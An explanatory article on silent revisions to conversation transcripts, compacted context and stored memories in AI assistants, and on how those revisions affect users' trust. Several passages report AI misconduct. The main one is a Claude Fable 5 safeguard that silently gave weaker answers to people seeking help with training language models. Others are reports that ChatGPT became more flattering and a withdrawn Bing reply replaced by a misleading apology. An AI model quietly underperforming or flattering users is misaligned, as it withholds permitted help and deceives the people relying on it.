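# Silent changes to conversation history and memory in AI assistants, and their effect on users' trust

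## What an AI assistant keeps of a conversation, and when a change to it is silent

An AI assistant is a chat service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, in which a language model replies to a user's messages. People go back to these conversations, as they do to old emails, to check a figure or reread advice. But the service may replace a reply, swap the early part of a long conversation for a summary, or rewrite what it has stored about the user, and it does not always mention the change or keep the old version. A silent revision is a change of this kind that the service does not tell the user about when it happens.

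Suppose a tenant who wants to move out pastes her lease into a chat and asks how much notice she owes her landlord. The assistant answers 60 days. Three weeks later she returns to write the letter, and the record now shows 30. If the lease requires 60, she will send the letter too late and may owe another month's rent. If the lease requires 30, the change corrected the answer but made the record of what the assistant told her false.

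### Three records

"The record" in that story could be any of three things. The transcript is the conversation as the user sees it on screen. The context is the text the service gives the model for its next reply. The memory store is information about the user that the service keeps and supplies to later conversations, such as a note that she is moving out in spring and owes 60 days' notice.

Most users see only the transcript, and they reasonably assume that the model is working from the same text. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison discovered by accident that ChatGPT had begun to add a summary of a user's past conversations to each new one, without showing it in the transcript. He had given it a photo of a dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives, which he had not mentioned in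 that chat. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) complains that such material can "invisibly affect" what the model produces.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the service stores saved memories separately from the chat history. Deleting a chat therefore does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat unchanged. Users can open a high-level summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it may omit details.

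### How the service produces a reply

The model has no recollection of its own. It takes in a text, writes a continuation, and carries nothing over to the next request. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and the University of Cambridge's *Keeping track of information*, a teaching page, gives students the same warning. The impression of a continuous conversation comes from the software around the model, which repeats roughly these steps at every turn:

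1. The user sends a message, and the application adds it to the stored conversation.
2. The service assembles the context: its own instructions, anything it selects from the memory store, the earlier messages from both sides, and the new message.
3. If the result is too long, the service cuts or condenses it.
4. The model receives this text and writes a reply.
5. The application displays the reply and stores it, ready for the next turn.

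So when the tenant asks a follow-up question, "60 days" reaches the model only as a line of text, labelled as the assistant's earlier turn. The model has no private copy to compare it with. Developers can even write earlier assistant turns themselves. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide to the interface through which other software sends requests to Claude, states that these turns need not have come from Claude. Some newer interfaces store the conversation on the provider's side, so the developer need not resend it, but the model still depends on the text it receives.

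Step three exists because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one request. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The newest Claude models have a window of a million tokens in the chat product. Many older ones have 200,000, which is about 500 pages according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* One evening's questions about a lease will fit easily, but a chat that runs for months and includes long documents may not. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to select the relevant part of the history for each request, since they cannot send all of it every time.

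### Six ways a record changes

- Regeneration: the user asks for a new reply to the same message, and it takes the place of the first on the screen.
- An edited message: the user rewrites something they sent earlier, and the conversation continues from the new wording without the replies that followed the old one.
- A withdrawn reply: the service removes a reply after showing some or all of it, typically because a safety filter flagged the text.
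- A revised memory: the service rewrites an entry in the memory store.
- Compaction: the service replaces the earlier part of a long context with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model.
- Deletion: the user or the service removes a chat, a memory or a piece of the context outright.

Compaction is the least familiar of these. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes one version for developers. The software counts tokens after each reply and, once the count passes a threshold (100,000 by default), prompts the model to write a summary under set headings, including the task, the current state of the work and the user's preferences. The summary then replaces the whole message history in the context. In Anthropic's example, about 100,000 tokens shrink to two or three thousand, and Claude carries on from the summary "as if it were the original conversation history". Anthropic says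 the method is a poor fit for tasks that need precise recall of early details. A notice period mentioned on the first page of a long chat is one such detail.

Most of these changes have ordinary engineering reasons. The context window is finite, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* adds that the quality of replies falls as a conversation grows, so a shorter context can give the user a better answer. Stored memories go out of date. A service may also withdraw a reply because it showed the text before the content filter had finished checking it. In 2023 Microsoft announced an option for its Azure OpenAI service that ran content filters alongside the model, so that text would reach the reader without waiting for the filter, which could then flag a sentence already on the screen. These are good reasons for making the changes, but they do not explain why a service would make them without telling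 anyone.

### Whether the user was told, and whether the earlier version survives

Two questions sort the changes. Did the service tell the user at the time? And can the user still read the earlier version?

| | The user can read the earlier version | The user cannot read it |
|---|---|---|
| **The service tells the user** | A summary replaces old messages in the context, and the application greys them out | A filter removes a reply, and a notice appears in its place |
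| **The service does not tell the user** | The service clears old material from the context and leaves the transcript whole | The service rewrites a stored memory and offers no earlier version |

A change that the user requested is not silent, whatever happens to the old text, because someone who presses a button for a new answer knows they will get one. They may still lose something they wanted. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, ZhurinovBeket complained that the previous answer vanished after a regeneration and that there was no way to restore it.

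Dartmouth College's own chat service belongs in the first cell. Compaction is off until the user turns it on, and the user chooses how full the context window must be before it starts. An optional overlay, described in Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction*, greys out the messages that have left the active context and marks the boundary with a divider. Users can click the divider to read and correct the summary. Claude's chat product fits the same cell less clearly. It preserves the full chat, but the only sign of compaction that Anthropic mentions is that users may occasionally notice Claude "organizing its thoughts".

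In March 2026, users of Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, reported a change that they could see but not undo. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, they wrote that whole replies were disappearing, either partway through or after completion, leaving only the words "Content blocked". Previously, they said, the text had stopped at the offending point and the rest had stayed readable. One user began recording the screen to find out what the model had written. Forum complaints cannot establish how often this happened, and someone who appeared to be on Google's staff replied that the system seemed to be working as intended.

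Clearing old search results and file contents from the context is a silent but recoverable change. Anthropic offers developers a function that does this automatically just before the text reaches the model, while the application keeps the full history. The developer receives a count of the cleared items, and the model receives a placeholder for each one. The developer decides whether to tell the user, so the model may get notice of the gap when the user does not.

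ChatGPT's revised memories are the best candidate for the last cell. In the example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The announcement mentions no notice to the user when this happens, and OpenAI lists version history only among the controls for saved memories, on some plans. The placement is tentative because a user who still has the original chat can work out what the memory used to be based on.

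Users who can read the old version of a conversation cannot always compare it with the new one. When developers use OpenAI's compaction, OpenAI returns the shortened context in encrypted form and calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A user of an application that relies on compaction might see every original message on the screen but have no way to check what the model now has instead.

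### How the records come to disagree

Suppose the tenant's chat grew long and the service compacted it. Her lease mentions two periods, 60 days for notice and 30 days for the return of the deposit, and the summary gives the wrong one for notice: "tenant must give 30 days' notice". The error is only in the context. The transcript still has 60 days, as does the note saved to the memory store on the first evening.

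She asks whether the assistant has told her 60. The service sends the model only the summary and her question. The summary gives the notice period as 30 throughout, so the model replies that it said 30 all along. This reply is consistent with the summary, and nobody at the company intended to mislead her. But if she scrolls up, she will see the assistant's original answer of 60 still on her screen.

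Compaction can lead to a false denial, but a service could be designed to prevent this by looking up the original chat before answering a question about it. Anthropic states that Claude can refer back to the preserved chat after a summary has replaced part of it.

The transcript could instead be the record that is wrong. If it now has 30, the first reply is gone, and the memory store still has 60, she would see 30 in the old chat, but the assistant would bring up 60 unprompted in a new one. She couldn't tell from either screen which figure came first. This case is more hypothetical, because the silent changes that OpenAI and Anthropic document affect the context and the memory store, not the text on the screen.

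A model's account of its own earlier conduct is about as accurate as the text it has received. A user in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* described something close to the sincere denial. The interface displayed "Content blocked" while the model wrote that "there are no blocks or filters on my end". A filter that runs outside the model and leaves no trace in the context would explain both messages. By contrast, when Willison asked about the sign, ChatGPT correctly answered that he had mentioned Half Moon Bay before, because the summary of his past chats was in the context.

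### Epistemic trust and self-trust

Epistemic trust is the willingness to rely on a source for what is true, and here the source is the assistant together with its record. Self-trust is a person's confidence in their own memory and judgment. The tenant remembers 60 but reads 30, so either the record has changed or she has misremembered. Believing the first would weaken her trust in the assistant, and believing the second would weaken her trust in herself.

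If she blames the record, her epistemic trust falls, and probably not just in that one figure. She can't tell which other answers have changed, so she also doubts replies that nobody has touched. If she blames herself, her self-trust falls, though in this case she was not at fault. She seems more likely to blame herself when the assistant flatly contradicts her, and when she has been using the chat as external memory, relying on it instead of remembering. Because she didn't try to memorise the number, she has only a faint recollection to set against a clear line of text.

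Losing trust is not always harmful. A person who relies less on an unreliable record has learned something true about it. People also misremember, so sometimes the assistant will be right and the user wrong. When a change is silent and the earlier version can't be recovered, the user can't tell these situations apart. If the tenant could see the earlier version, she could settle the matter in a minute and adjust whichever kind of trust was misplaced.

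### Kinds of evidence

Product documents describe how a company intends a feature to work, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails. Forum complaints show that something happened to particular people, but not how common it is. Stored memories that users donate to researchers are closer to everyday use, though the users who volunteer may not be typical. Researchers who test models can measure exactly what a rewritten conversation leaves out, because they have both versions, but these tests don't show how a user would react.

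The main evidence on how people react to silent changes comes from psychology experiments that secretly altered participants' notes or choices and checked whether they noticed. How well those results apply to a chat log depends on how closely it resembles a notebook or a questionnaire. Other experiments test what people recall after talking with a chatbot, which is the right setting but a somewhat different question. Philosophical work can clarify what counts as gaslighting, and the rules for correcting records in medicine, finance and archives offer procedures that assistants might borrow. Few experiments have silently altered a live consumer chat and then tracked the user's trust, so most conclusions about trust are inferred from these related settings.

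## What interfaces do with regenerated, edited and withdrawn replies

The tenant's chat might show 30 where it once showed 60 because she pressed "Try again" on the first evening, or fixed a typo in her question, and then forgot. Either action produces a new reply, which replaces the first one on screen. Whether she can get the first reply back depends on which assistant she used and, with ChatGPT, on the month.

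ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree in which each message links to the one before it. Regenerating a reply adds a second branch from the same question. Editing a message also starts a new branch, and the replies to the old wording stay on the old branch. The screen shows one path through the tree, so a reply can disappear from the screen while the company still has it. A user in *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, found this tree structure by inspecting the data that the server sent to the browser.

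### What four products keep

Someone who edits an earlier message in Claude sees a notice below the editing box: "Editing this message will create a new conversation branch." It adds that arrows lead back to the old branch. The wording is from Artificial Ideas' *What the Edit Button Actually Does in ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026), a hands-on comparison that Claude Opus 4.7 drafted and the site last verified on 5 May 2026. An AI-drafted article is not a strong source, but this one includes a screenshot of the notice and fits what Anthropic has announced. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), users can edit and retry earlier messages to create new branches even in a chat that Claude has ended, which it does only in extreme cases such as persistent abuse. Anthropic kept this option so that people would not lose long conversations.

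Claude works only from the branch on the screen. If the tenant edits her question and Claude now answers 30, she can still open the earlier answer of 60 with one click, but it is not in Claude's context. If she asks whether Claude ever told her 60, Claude may well deny it, even if no compaction has taken place.

Gemini, Google's assistant, seems to treat regenerated replies and edited prompts differently. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* says users can switch between versions of a regenerated reply with arrows, though they can regenerate only the most recent one. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* says that editing a prompt produces a new response, but not what happens to the first. When the site Artificial Ideas tried editing a prompt, the original question and reply both disappeared from the thread. There were no arrows, and the sidebar still listed the chat under its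 old title. Google had apparently changed this within the previous couple of weeks, since earlier write-ups described edits that left the original exchange in place. One site's test in one week of May is thin evidence, and Google may have changed the feature again. But a user who wants to keep an old Gemini answer would be safer sending a follow-up message than editing the original prompt.

GitHub (2025) introduced message editing and reloaded responses in Copilot Chat, its assistant for programmers, as a public preview. Users can see a history of the versions and switch between them to compare.

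ChatGPT used to work much like Claude, with a small counter such as "1/2" beside any message that had more than one version. By early September 2026, according to users in *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT*, a "version history" had replaced the version arrows, older versions opened only as new chats, and temporary chats had lost their versions. Opening an older version now relied on branching, which OpenAI had introduced a year earlier as an extra. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025) describes how "Branch in new chat" copies a conversation up to a chosen message and leaves the original intact.

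| Product | First reply after regeneration | Original after the user edits a message | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Kept in a version history; opens as a new chat | The same | Users in *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT*, by early September 2026 |
| Claude | Kept as a branch | Kept as a branch, with a notice | Anthropic, August 2025; Artificial Ideas, May 2026 |
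| Gemini | Kept behind arrows, for the latest reply only | Gone from the thread | Google, undated; Artificial Ideas, May 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | Kept in a history | Kept in a history | GitHub, February 2025 |

### How ChatGPT hid earlier versions

The change to ChatGPT followed months of trouble with the arrows. In the long 2026 thread, users reported that the arrows had disappeared from both old and new chats. Some could find the text of an earlier reply through the search box but could not open the reply itself. One person lost access to an answer that had taken ChatGPT 38 minutes to generate. Another argued that if OpenAI had removed the feature on purpose, it should have announced the removal in advance so that people could save important content.

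OpenAI's support staff gave users different explanations. They told one user that a specialist team would review the problem, which suggests a fault. But they told ZhurinovBeket, whose previous answers vanished whenever he regenerated, that "Try again" is now designed to replace the old response and that no setting restores the earlier behaviour. They suggested typing "regenerate" as a new message instead, which leaves both answers in view. That is sound advice, but the explanation seems to cover only what appears on screen, since the user who inspected the server's data found the edited versions still there.

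On 21 August 2026, the arrows for switching between versions of a message in ChatGPT began to disappear again. Users in *Urgent regression* (2026) could bring back the version counter by editing or regenerating a message, but it vanished when they reloaded the page. One user reported being "deep in an alternative response thread" one night and finding the next day that ChatGPT displayed a different branch, with no way to leave it.

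That is the closest documented match to the tenant's problem. A user read one reply in the evening and found another in its place the next day, without having asked for any change. Both replies had existed all along, so no one had reworded anything, but the user could not have known that from the screen. However, this is a single user's account of what looks like a display fault.

Users could still recover the versions by adding "?message" to the end of a chat's web address or by opening the chat through an image in their library, though few people would think to try either. People who used ChatGPT only on a phone were worse off, at least for a time. According to a support reply to Tommy30 in *Version switcher arrows missing*, the version selector was available only on the web and desktop versions, so on a phone a reply with five versions would look as if it had only one.

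OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for 10 August to 10 September 2026 do not mention the arrows or the version history that replaced them, although they include small features such as a Snake game that some people could see while waiting for an image. An entry for 21 August announces that long chats now load in sections instead of all at once. OpenAI does not link this to the loss of the arrows, but the two may be connected, since a browser that has loaded only part of the conversation tree might not be able to display every branch.

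The help pages have changed too. When a user in *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses* complained that they could edit only their latest message, someone replied with a link to a section of an OpenAI help article on editing messages and retrying responses. By late October 2026, OpenAI had updated the article for its newer models under the title *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and the section was no longer there. Readers would need a saved copy to check the earlier rule.

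### Exports and shared links

A user who suspects that a chat has changed can ask for an export of their data. For one person in *Urgent regression*, the ChatGPT export included an HTML file, which opens as a web page and did not show the hidden branches, and a JSON file, a structured format meant for software, which did contain them. The user uploaded about six conversations in JSON to one of OpenAI's models, told it what to look for, and recovered everything in two minutes. If the tenant opened only the HTML file, she might see 30 and no sign of the earlier 60.

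This too is one person's experience, but users had reported a similar loss before. In *ChatGPT's first message Edit button and edited conversation gone (restored Sept 13)*, a thread about that earlier loss of edited messages, a user recommended the data export, describing it as "a jumbled mess of your inaccessible chats". OpenAI provides no data export from ChatGPT Business workspaces, so their users don't have this option.

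Shared links can also preserve what an assistant said. A link from a personal ChatGPT account leads to a snapshot of the conversation as it stood when the owner created or last updated the link, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, revised in early December 2026. Claude's links also lead to a snapshot, which includes the messages sent before sharing, and unsharing and sharing again updates it, according to Anthropic's undated *Share and unshare chats*. So if the tenant had sent her sister a link on the first evening, it might still show 60 after her own screen had changed to 30.

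A shared ChatGPT link is harder to fake than a screenshot because it sits on OpenAI's own website. But its owner can update it, and deleting the original conversation deletes the link too. A recipient can get a more durable record by continuing the shared conversation, which creates a separate copy in their own account that the owner can't remove. A ChatGPT data export may not reveal what an earlier snapshot contained, since the only details OpenAI lists for shared links are the link's identifier, the conversation's identifier, the title and the anonymity setting.

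A snapshot can also leave out what a reader needs to judge the reply. Claude's snapshots omit attached files and the raw data retrieved from connected services, so the tenant's sister would see the answer about the lease but not the lease itself. ChatGPT's may include uploaded files, but ChatGPT also lets people share a single response without the rest of the conversation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says whether a snapshot includes the other versions of a regenerated reply.

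The behavior of links shared within a company's workspace is even less certain. OpenAI warns on its page that these links can include messages added after sharing, but its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* states that later messages are not added automatically. One page may be out of date, so an employee who needs a fixed record would do better to save the text.

### Replies withdrawn after the user has begun to read

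Regeneration and editing start with the user, but a filter that acts after a reply has begun to appear can remove text without the user asking, even while they are reading it.

The best-known early case of a withdrawn reply is from February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing Chat wrote a list of destructive acts in a conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. The list then disappeared, and an apology replaced it, saying that Bing did not know enough to discuss the subject. In January 2025 the Guardian reported that users of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had seen it begin to answer politically sensitive questions and then replace the answer with a suggestion to discuss something else.

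In both cases the user could see that something was gone, so the removal was not silent. But the replacement text was misleading about the reason, since Bing had just talked about the subject at some length. The "Content blocked" label that Google AI Studio users complained about in March 2026 was blunter and more accurate, but they couldn't reread the reply either.

Anthropic now goes further in explaining itself. Its Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 models run behind automated safety checks, which can stop a reply after it has begun. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* sets out what follows in most of the affected categories, such as risky requests about cybersecurity:

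1. The check blocks the request, either before any output or midway through the reply.
2. The service runs the same request again on a less capable model, in the same conversation.
3. A notice tells the user that the model has switched, and a label on the new reply names the model that wrote it.

Users can turn off the automatic switch, in which case the conversation pauses and they decide what to do. The checks also cover web pages, files and stored memories that the model reads, so a user can lose a reply because of text they never typed. The notice matters more in those cases because nothing in the user's own message would explain the interruption. Anthropic does not say whether the half-written reply stays on the screen, but it says it charges for the tokens produced before the block, so a customer may be paying for text they can no longer read.

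Since October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 in ChatGPT can begin answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and then add more findings without another prompt. OpenAI describes adding to the reply but does not mention correcting what is already there. Someone who reads the first paragraph and closes the tab may later find a longer answer than they remember.

### Has a provider reworded an old reply?

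None of the help pages, release notes or forum threads cited above documents a company quietly changing the wording of an old reply, though people who have seen a reply vanish may suspect that this happens. The complaints are about missing replies and versions that users can't reach.

In 2024, Gemini had a feature that let users select part of a reply and have Gemini rewrite it in place. Lifehacker used it to lengthen the cardio sessions in a workout plan. The new text replaced the old, but the user had asked for the change, could undo it, and saw the message "Draft modified by user" above the result.

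The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because few people keep copies of replies that would let them notice a change. A screenshot would be weak evidence, because it records what one account displayed at one moment, and a reworded reply would look the same as a switch to another branch. Two exports of the same conversation from different dates would be better evidence if a message had the same identifier and position in both but different text. Help pages can't settle the question, because an interface can behave in ways they don't describe. For example, ChatGPT's arrows went missing while the versions were still in storage.

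Some users who suspect that a chat was rewritten have probably been switched to a different model. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT, it moved users who had selected "Latest" to the new model. OpenAI also says that users who reach a limit may continue with a different model. The tenant could ask her question again in the same chat and get 30 from one model after another had answered 60. Both answers would still be in her record, unaltered.

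A silent change to how an assistant answers can damage trust even when it alters no stored reply. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that silently gave weaker answers to people seeking help with training advanced language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics found it hard to trust any of the company's releases after that. Much of the anger was about not being told. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that does this without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Within days Anthropic replaced the hidden measure with a visible switch to an older model, but it kept the restriction, which a spokesperson defended to Fortune (2026) on national security grounds.

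When a user regenerates an old reply, a newer model may write the replacement. Someone who opens a chat from last spring and presses "Try again" sees the current model's answer, and the one they originally relied on moves into the version history, if the product has one.

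## How stored memories are written and revised: product documents and donated data

If the tenant starts a new chat to write her letter instead of reopening the old one, ChatGPT will rely on what it has stored about her lease, and those memories can change too. In 2024, the memory store was a list of short entries that a user could check in settings. In the system OpenAI introduced in June 2026, a background process writes and rewrites the memories.

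### From a saved list to a background process

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 with a small share of ChatGPT's users. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), people could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details on its own. If a parent mentioned that her toddler loved jellyfish, ChatGPT might later design a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. Users could open the list of saved memories and delete any entry.

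That September, after feedback from the test, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice that appeared when ChatGPT changed its memory. Users could open the full list of memories from the notice. The timing was good because users saw the notice while they still remembered what they had typed.

In April 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on "insights" from all of a user's past conversations, which is how Willison's home town got into his dog picture. The insights came from the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that reviews past chats and updates what ChatGPT remembers. According to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*, saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details from past chats "can change over time". OpenAI advised people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember.

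ChatGPT then began to manage the saved list automatically too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* reported that it ranked entries by how recently and how often the user had mentioned the subject. A notice period, which people mention once and need exactly months later, could therefore sink down the list. ChatGPT erased nothing, and users could change the ranking, but an entry could lose influence over replies while its wording stayed the same.

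By December 2025 users could also undo changes to their saved memories, at least if they had the "view history" option. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* from that month describes this option, which let people see their saved memories as they stood on earlier dates and restore them.

The June 2026 version of dreaming can work without the saved list. OpenAI says the earlier version was never good enough to do so. The new version writes a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. OpenAI said in its 4 June release note that ChatGPT now updates memories automatically and keeps track of the details it determines are most important. Paying users in the United States got the system first. OpenAI had cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth and planned to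 include them within weeks. It promised to notify all users when the new system reached their account. Users can learn from this notice that their memories will change from now on, but not when a particular memory changes.

OpenAI's case for the new system was that the saved list went stale, depended on users to tidy it, and could contain conflicting entries. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company's example of a conflict, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle", but these statements don't contradict each other. The runner may have given up on the race, or may be training again in a fortnight. If the process turns the pair into one current statement, the result will be a guess unless the runner has mentioned which is true.

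### When a plan becomes a past event

OpenAI's demonstration shows the benefit of automatic revision. A user back home in California asks for takeout that is still open. With an outdated memory, ChatGPT assumes he is still in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning, and recommends all-night restaurants there. With the updated memory, it lists places near his house.

The better answer depends on the revision described earlier, in which "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Suppose another user told ChatGPT in spring about the same plan but cancelled her trip in June. OpenAI does not say what evidence the process needs before it makes the change. If the date is enough, ChatGPT now has a record of a trip that never happened. The old entry accurately recorded what she had planned, and anyone who read it in September could have seen that it was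 out of date. The new entry looks current but is false. Changing the entry to "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would have been accurate whether or not she went.

If she told ChatGPT about the cancellation in an ordinary chat, the process could pick it up, since it draws on many conversations. That is an advantage over the saved list, where the old entry might have stayed until she deleted it. But she might have mentioned the cancellation in a chat the process doesn't use. Temporary chats do not update memories, according to OpenAI's help page, and what a user writes in a locked chat does not personalize regular ones while the lock is on. Projects can also have a separate memory. Most likely she never mentioned the cancellation at all, since people tell an assistant about a trip to get help planning it and have less reason to report that it was cancelled.

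In the Singapore case the damage is small, because the user knows whether she went. The same kind of error could harm the tenant more. Suppose ChatGPT has stored "You're giving notice on 1 April", but she waits until 22 April and doesn't mention the delay. ChatGPT later changes the entry to "You gave notice on 1 April". In May she asks when her rent obligation ends, and ChatGPT counts 60 days from the wrong date and gives her 31 May instead of 21 June. She will probably catch the mistake if the reply mentions 1 April, but if it gives only the end date, she may book movers for the wrong day.

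This case is hypothetical, and OpenAI may well have safeguards it hasn't described. A carefully designed system could ask her whether she had sent the letter, or keep the entry as a plan until it found evidence that she had.

### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI tested how well three generations of memory stay current: the saved list of 2024, the 2025 combination of that list with early dreaming, and the 2026 system. The Decoder reported that the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. The only source for the 2024 score, 9.4%, is AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, which is not very reliable. It attributes to OpenAI's release notes a sentence that is not in the 4 June entry, and it describes the evaluation as having two categories when OpenAI lists three.

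The other two categories are recalling facts and following preferences. Recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% and then 82.8%, and following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. OpenAI measured all of these scores on its own product.

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT's memory stays current by giving it prompts whose correct answers change over time and checking its replies. The test measures the accuracy of the replies, which can differ from the accuracy of the stored entries. In 2026, ChatGPT still answered about a quarter of the prompts incorrectly. That share may not apply to everyday replies, because OpenAI chose prompts for which timing mattered.

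OpenAI does not mention cancelled or postponed plans in its description of the test. If the test assumes that every trip took place, a system that always rewrote plans as past events would score well, and the false memory of Singapore would count as a success. A fairer test would include plans that fell through, both with and without a later message saying so. It would also count how often the system changed a correct entry to an incorrect one.

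### What users can check and correct

| What the user can open | What it contains | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | An overview, which the user can correct | Details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, or that come from sources ChatGPT does not display individually |
| Sources, below a reply | Past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to the reply | Other things that shaped the reply |
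| Version history | Earlier versions of saved memories | Available only on some plans; OpenAI mentions none for the summary |

If the tenant finds "30 days" in the summary, she can highlight the words and enter a correction. But OpenAI's documents don't describe a way for her to find out whether the summary had "60 days" last week. Her best check is probably the Sources list, which may lead back to the original chat. OpenAI introduced the list in May 2026, a month before the new version of dreaming. It appears only when ChatGPT has used personal context in a reply, and it disappears from a conversation she shares through a link.

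She could also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her, as OpenAI suggests. The reply might include something the summary omits, but it can't be more complete than the context ChatGPT draws on.

Removing a memory is harder than correcting one. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete the source. Someone who uses it on a painful or mistaken detail might reasonably think the detail was gone. If a user deletes everything in the summary and switches memory off, the past chats remain, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she switches memory back on. To remove a fact completely, she has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, every chat that mentions it (including archived ones) and any files or connected apps that contain it.

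OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, and it mentions no way for users to read them. The logs might help the company investigate a complaint made within that time, but a user who first notices the problem in the seventh week would be too late.

Some users can go back to the saved list, which OpenAI now calls "legacy". This gives them separate entries again and, on some plans, version history. They lose automatic updating, so an old address or a finished trip may stay on the list until they remove it. For a notice period, which has to be exact and rarely changes, the older system looks safer.

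In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated Enterprise workspaces, OpenAI disables the new memory system by default and tells customers not to enter protected health information when using it, because the company's contract for handling such data does not cover the feature. The restriction concerns privacy law rather than accuracy, but it keeps the automatic summary away from some of the records where a wrong entry could do the most harm.

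### Requests for pinned memories and version history

Some users did not want the automatic system. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, the user Deltarune argued that a generated summary cannot preserve exact details and exceptions as reliably as entries a person chose to store.

Another user in the thread had treated saved memories as working instructions, such as how to revise a draft and when to ask a clarifying question. They could find and fix a wrong memory when each was a separate entry, but once the memories became a summary, they could no longer tell known facts from ChatGPT's inferences. They asked for a way to pin memories "so they aren't rewritten, merged, or abstracted away", and for version history or a way to export and import the whole store. They also reported that ChatGPT had become more flattering since the change, though a new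 model or a change to its instructions could have had the same effect.

Another post gave hypothetical examples of what a summary might lose. Detailed notes on someone's health, medication and follow-up dates could shrink to a line about insomnia and sleep medication, and years of business context could become "the user works in jewelry". The writer compared the saved memories to a database and the summary to a dashboard. The examples are consistent with OpenAI's warning that the summary may omit details, and two other people in the thread described losing instructions they had saved on purpose.

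Someone who signed as Mark G., apparently an OpenAI staff member, replied that the summary "is not intended to replace Saved Memories". He later passed the complaints on to the team. His assurance is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's release note, which presents the saved list as something to "revert to", and its help page, which describes switching between the two experiences. Users can still have a saved list, but the forum thread suggests that some did not realize they had to switch back to get the old behaviour.

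These users wanted to mark a few entries as theirs so that the background process would not change them. Most had no objection to a summary in addition to the list. Pinning "60 days' notice" would have protected the tenant's entry from an unprompted rewrite, but it would also have left the entry out of date if her landlord later changed the terms.

### What 80 people's data show

The best evidence of what ends up in ordinary users' stored memories comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), since product documents and complaints can't show this. The researchers studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, recruited through the research platform Prolific, who had requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Almost all lived in the United States or Europe, and nearly three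 quarters were men.

At that time, ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool called "bio", which left a standard message in the exported data each time. The researchers searched for these messages and matched each one to the text ChatGPT had stored and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. In conversations that produced memories, about one in eleven user messages led to one.

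To determine who had started these updates, Dash and colleagues searched each user's message for words that signal a request, such as "remember", "note that", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". They found such words in only 84 messages (4%) and counted the other 96% as started by the system.

This method misses requests such as "From now on, call me Sam", which has none of the listed words, and wrongly counts instructions such as "Save this as a spreadsheet", which has one but isn't about memory. The listed words are also English, and 30 of the 65 people with memories mainly used another language, so the search may have missed an Italian who typed "ricorda". If it missed every request from those 30 people, and they made requests about as often as the English speakers did, the true share would be nearer 8%, and the system would still have started more than nine updates in ten.

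ChatGPT had introduced its "Memory updated" notice in 2024, so many of the donors may have seen that an entry had appeared, even if they hadn't requested it. The nine in ten memories that ChatGPT saved without a request therefore can't all be assumed to be silent. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, so these saves didn't break its rules.

The researchers then checked how closely the memories matched what people had written. For each memory, they calculated what fraction of its words also appeared in the user's messages and earlier memories. The average overlap was 47% when they compared the memory only with the message that triggered it, 63% with the user's messages in the conversation so far, 70% when they added earlier memories from that conversation, and 84% when they also added memories from past conversations. Their headline figure, that 84% of memories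 were directly grounded in what the user said, is this last average, so it doesn't measure how many memories were correct.

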